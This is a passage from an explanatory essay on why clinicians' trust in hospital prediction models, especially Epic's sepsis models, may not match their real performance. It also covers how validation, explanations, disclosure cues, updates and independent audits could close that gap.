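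Most prediction models give a single risk with no sign of how uncertain it is, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025). Adding a confidence figure to each output could help a doctor decide whom to examine again. In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (2026), a study of heart disease, patients rated low-risk with low confidence had substantially more events than those rated low-risk with high confidence.

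But a confidence figure must itself be accurate, and *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can be wrong even when their stated confidence is high. Clinicians can also mistake other numbers for a confidence figure. The sepsis model tested in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Finally, a confidence figure calculated inside one model can't show that an equally good model would have disagreed.

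Barreñada and colleagues nonetheless reject the conclusion that hospitals should avoid such models. They argue that leaving patients better off overall is reason enough to use a model, even though another model would have treated some patients differently. This is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether to install an alert, but it helps a nurse much less with the patient in front of her. The researchers accordingly say that algorithms should inform care and not dictate it.

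### Performance at other hospitals

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Alerts could have helped most when clinicians were slow to treat sepsis, but the model flagged only 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

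Other hospitals got different results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the external validations of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
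| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did about as well as Epic had reported, and the others did worse. Part of the shortfall comes from tests on unusual patients, such as a readmission study of 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The pooled figures also hide differences between hospitals. The first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, so an accurate label would have needed a separate figure for each.

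Epic has since revised the model these results describe. Hospitals can retrain the second version, released in 2022, on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the first version at every site. A nurse who distrusts her hospital's alert because of the 2021 study may therefore be judging a model the hospital no longer runs. Her distrust may still be justified, because more than 100 organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

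Even the better model performs differently across health systems. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those settings, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught from 60% to about 42%. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert, but a nurse who reads "60% sensitivity" would not guess that they were left out.

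Published figures are usually the best evidence a hospital has before it collects its own, and they were a fair guide for the second sepsis model. This study does not show how the model performs without local retraining, because every site retrained it.

### Who checks the claims?

Epic could arrive at a higher performance figure than the Michigan researchers without misreporting anything. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of American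 health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Dutta and colleagues showed how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and compared the same scores with three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94 by the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 by the one most common in research, and 0.85 by the one for public health surveillance. A developer could truthfully report any of the three. The Medicare definition gave the highest AUC, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis by that definition (about 7%) than by the research definition (11%).

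Anyone verifying a claim about an AI system has to check both what it measures and whether the calculation is correct. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes treating a developer's statements as promises that others can check. Under this proposal, the developer supplies evidence that the system's probabilities are accurate, that it works for each relevant group of patients, and that it signals uncertainty when patients differ from those in its training data. The hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify this evidence. If performance later drops well below its level at installation, the hospital can have the model recalibrated, exclude a group of patients or suspend the system.

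Unlike a label, the proposal gives somebody the job of checking. But many of the measures have no accepted pass mark, so each hospital would have to decide what counts as a broken promise. A hospital that reads only the developer's documents would be checking whether they are complete, not whether they are true.

Developers can reply that they know their models best and that their customers would catch them if they exaggerated. Epic gives customers full details of how it developed the second version, but those details protect a large university hospital with its own data scientists much better than a small rural one.

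### Explanations that only look right

Many explanation methods run after the model has produced its output. They estimate which inputs mattered, often by fitting a simpler model to the complicated one, and the estimate can make medical sense even when it is wrong.

Suppose a sepsis model has learned that patients often have sepsis when a doctor has ordered a lactate test, a blood test that clinicians use when they suspect it. One patient with a lactate order also has a fever and a fast pulse, and the explanation lists only those two signs. The nurse finds this convincing because she would have looked for the same signs. She concludes that the score reflects the patient's condition, when it mostly reflects the doctor's suspicion. She will then expect the model to identify patients before anyone suspects sepsis, which is where it would fail. The example is invented, but Dutta and colleagues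 found that a sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Clinicians judge explanations by whether they make sense. Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which disorder to treat. The psychologists trusted it more because its explanations listed factors for and against each prediction, as they would themselves, and used totals like those of familiar questionnaires. The interviews examined how trust forms and did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The Dutch radiologists could not check faithfulness either, since they judged an AI by a list of nodule characteristics that two experts had written.

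An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. The nurse can take the patient's temperature and pulse whether or not the model used them, and she should act if they are alarming. But she can't use the explanation to predict when the model will go wrong. That requires testing the model, for instance by removing the lactate order from a copy of the record and leaving everything else unchanged. If the score falls sharply, the model was relying mainly on the order, which the explanation left out.

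### Authority, length and polish

An accurate disclosure can still raise trust for the wrong reasons. According to Liao and Sundar, people either work through a disclosure's content or judge by cues, which are signs that usually accompany quality. They rely on cues when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to work through the content, and a nurse on a night shift may lack all three.

The cues work through mental shortcuts. A certificate suggests that an authority has checked the system. An explanation suggests that the system is capable, even to someone who has not thought about its content, and numbers can suggest intelligence in the same way. In research on websites, people mentioned a site's look more often than any other reason for trusting it, and many links can make a page seem thorough. A long, well-designed model card could gain trust in these ways before anyone reads it.

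German students trusted an invented sepsis program more when it explained its scores, and British adults trusted an AI's predictions more after a longer introduction that disclosed a weakness. Mental shortcuts may explain both results, but neither experiment tested for them.

Liao and Sundar set three conditions that a cue must meet to deserve its influence. The developer has to use it truthfully, it has to be relevant to how good the model is, and it has to lead readers to the right level of trust. Researchers can test the third condition with the comparison suggested earlier, between a good system and a bad one. If clinicians trusted both equally, the cue would be influencing their trust without helping them tell the systems apart.

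Nobody on a ward can read every validation study, so a shortcut such as trusting a certificate is sensible if the certifier tested the system on similar patients. Liao and Sundar therefore want developers to make common shortcuts reliable. They favour expensive cues, such as audits, certification and comprehensive documentation, because a company with a poor product would find them harder to fake. They concede that this would burden small companies.

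The effort behind a cue is also an imperfect guide. Their examples of costly cues include user-friendly displays of explanations, which can trigger the shortcut they warn about. Since they wrote in 2022, language models have made long, polished documentation easy to produce, so its length is now weaker evidence that anyone took care over the product.

### Systems that change

The four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study moved to the second sepsis model without changing anything else about the alerts nurses received. The new model had different error rates and a different scoring scale, so any label or training session about the first version was out of date that day, as was whatever the nurses had learned from experience.

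Putting a version number and a date on every disclosure, and replacing it with each update, works for a sepsis model, which has one task and an output that someone can later compare with what happened to the patient. It works less well for general-purpose language models, which can produce text in response to almost any request. Hospitals already use generative AI, the broader category, to write notes from recordings of consultations, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) reports in its title that it has overtaken predictive AI.

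A doctor might use the same language model to summarise records and to draft replies to patients. A label cannot state a single purpose for such a model, and the model's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on the other. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) adds that performance depends on the information the model is given. Outdated diagnoses or a long, irrelevant chat history can spoil a strong model's output, and instructions become less reliable as developers add more of them to one prompt. Fluent text also leads patients and clinicians to overestimate it.

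Developers could instead describe one use at a time. A hospital can measure how often a particular version of a language model, with fixed instructions and a fixed selection of records, leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge summary, though it can't state an error rate for the model as a whole. That figure would no longer apply if the version, instructions or selection of records changed. Kelly's promises suit models that sort patients into categories, and the proposal mentions language models only as a possible future application.

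Zabolotnii and colleagues also propose letting a system do more only as evidence supports it. At first it would only flag possible problems. Once it had proved reliable, it could propose wording or priorities for a person to review. Only after further evidence could it act directly, within narrow limits and under supervision. This design proposal, which comes partly from a company called healthPrecision, does not test whether the stages make care safer.

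### What could fill the gaps

A hospital cannot learn from a general label whether published figures hold for its own patients, but it can find out by running the system silently. Dutta and colleagues trained the sepsis model on about 250,000 of their own encounters, then let it score every adult patient for five and a half months without showing the scores to clinicians. It worked better in the emergency department than in intensive care, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.76 for predicting sepsis within eight hours.

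Small hospitals would struggle to do the same. The two smallest hospitals in the study had 102 septic patients between them in that time. If one of them had 51 and the model caught 60% of cases on average, the measured share could range from about 47% to 73% by chance alone. Such hospitals would have to pool their results with similar ones or wait years.

Monitoring after installation can catch later changes, and Kelly suggests repeating the checks every year and whenever the model or the patients change. But when people act on an alert, their actions affect its evaluation. The research definition of sepsis counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a nurse to get both started for a patient with some organ dysfunction, the patient may count as septic and the alert as correct. If everyone overlooks a septic patient, that patient is not counted as septic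 and the model's miss is not recorded. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant difference, though every site had already been using the older alert.

Patients the AI misses are also hard to find in incident reports. *MDEF-AI* argues that if a patient is harmed because a nurse relied on the absence of an alert, the record shows a clinician's oversight and doesn't mention the AI. The paper doesn't test this argument with data, but it suggests that hospitals should review a sample of patients who triggered no alert, as well as the alerts that clinicians dismissed.

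Outcome feedback lets clinicians judge a system by its track record, and lay people in the speed-dating experiment responded to it more than to explanations. But a single nurse sees too few alerts to learn much from her own feedback alone. In 20 alerts, she would expect about three correct ones if one in seven is right and five if one in four is right, and either rate could easily produce either number by chance. She would learn more from results for the whole ward, broken down by type of patient.

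Supervised practice lets clinicians see a system's mistakes before those mistakes can cause harm. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, another sepsis tool, trained nurses during the first two weeks of a pilot, met monthly with emergency department leaders and changed the workflow after a month of feedback. They also recommend having a respected clinician champion the system. A champion may win colleagues over whether or not the tool is good, so the endorsement is a cue of the kind Liao and Sundar describe. Practice would improve clinicians' judgment more if it included cases where the system is wrong and a record of how clinicians handled them.

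Independent auditors could do the checking, since they neither sold the system nor chose it. They could apply several definitions of sepsis, publish poor results and do the work for hospitals that lack the staff. But they are slow: the Michigan validation appeared three years after Epic released its first sepsis model, and the first large multicentre validation of the second version took more than three. Hospitals were using both models on patients during those years, so they would need their own silent tests and monitoring while they waited for an audit.
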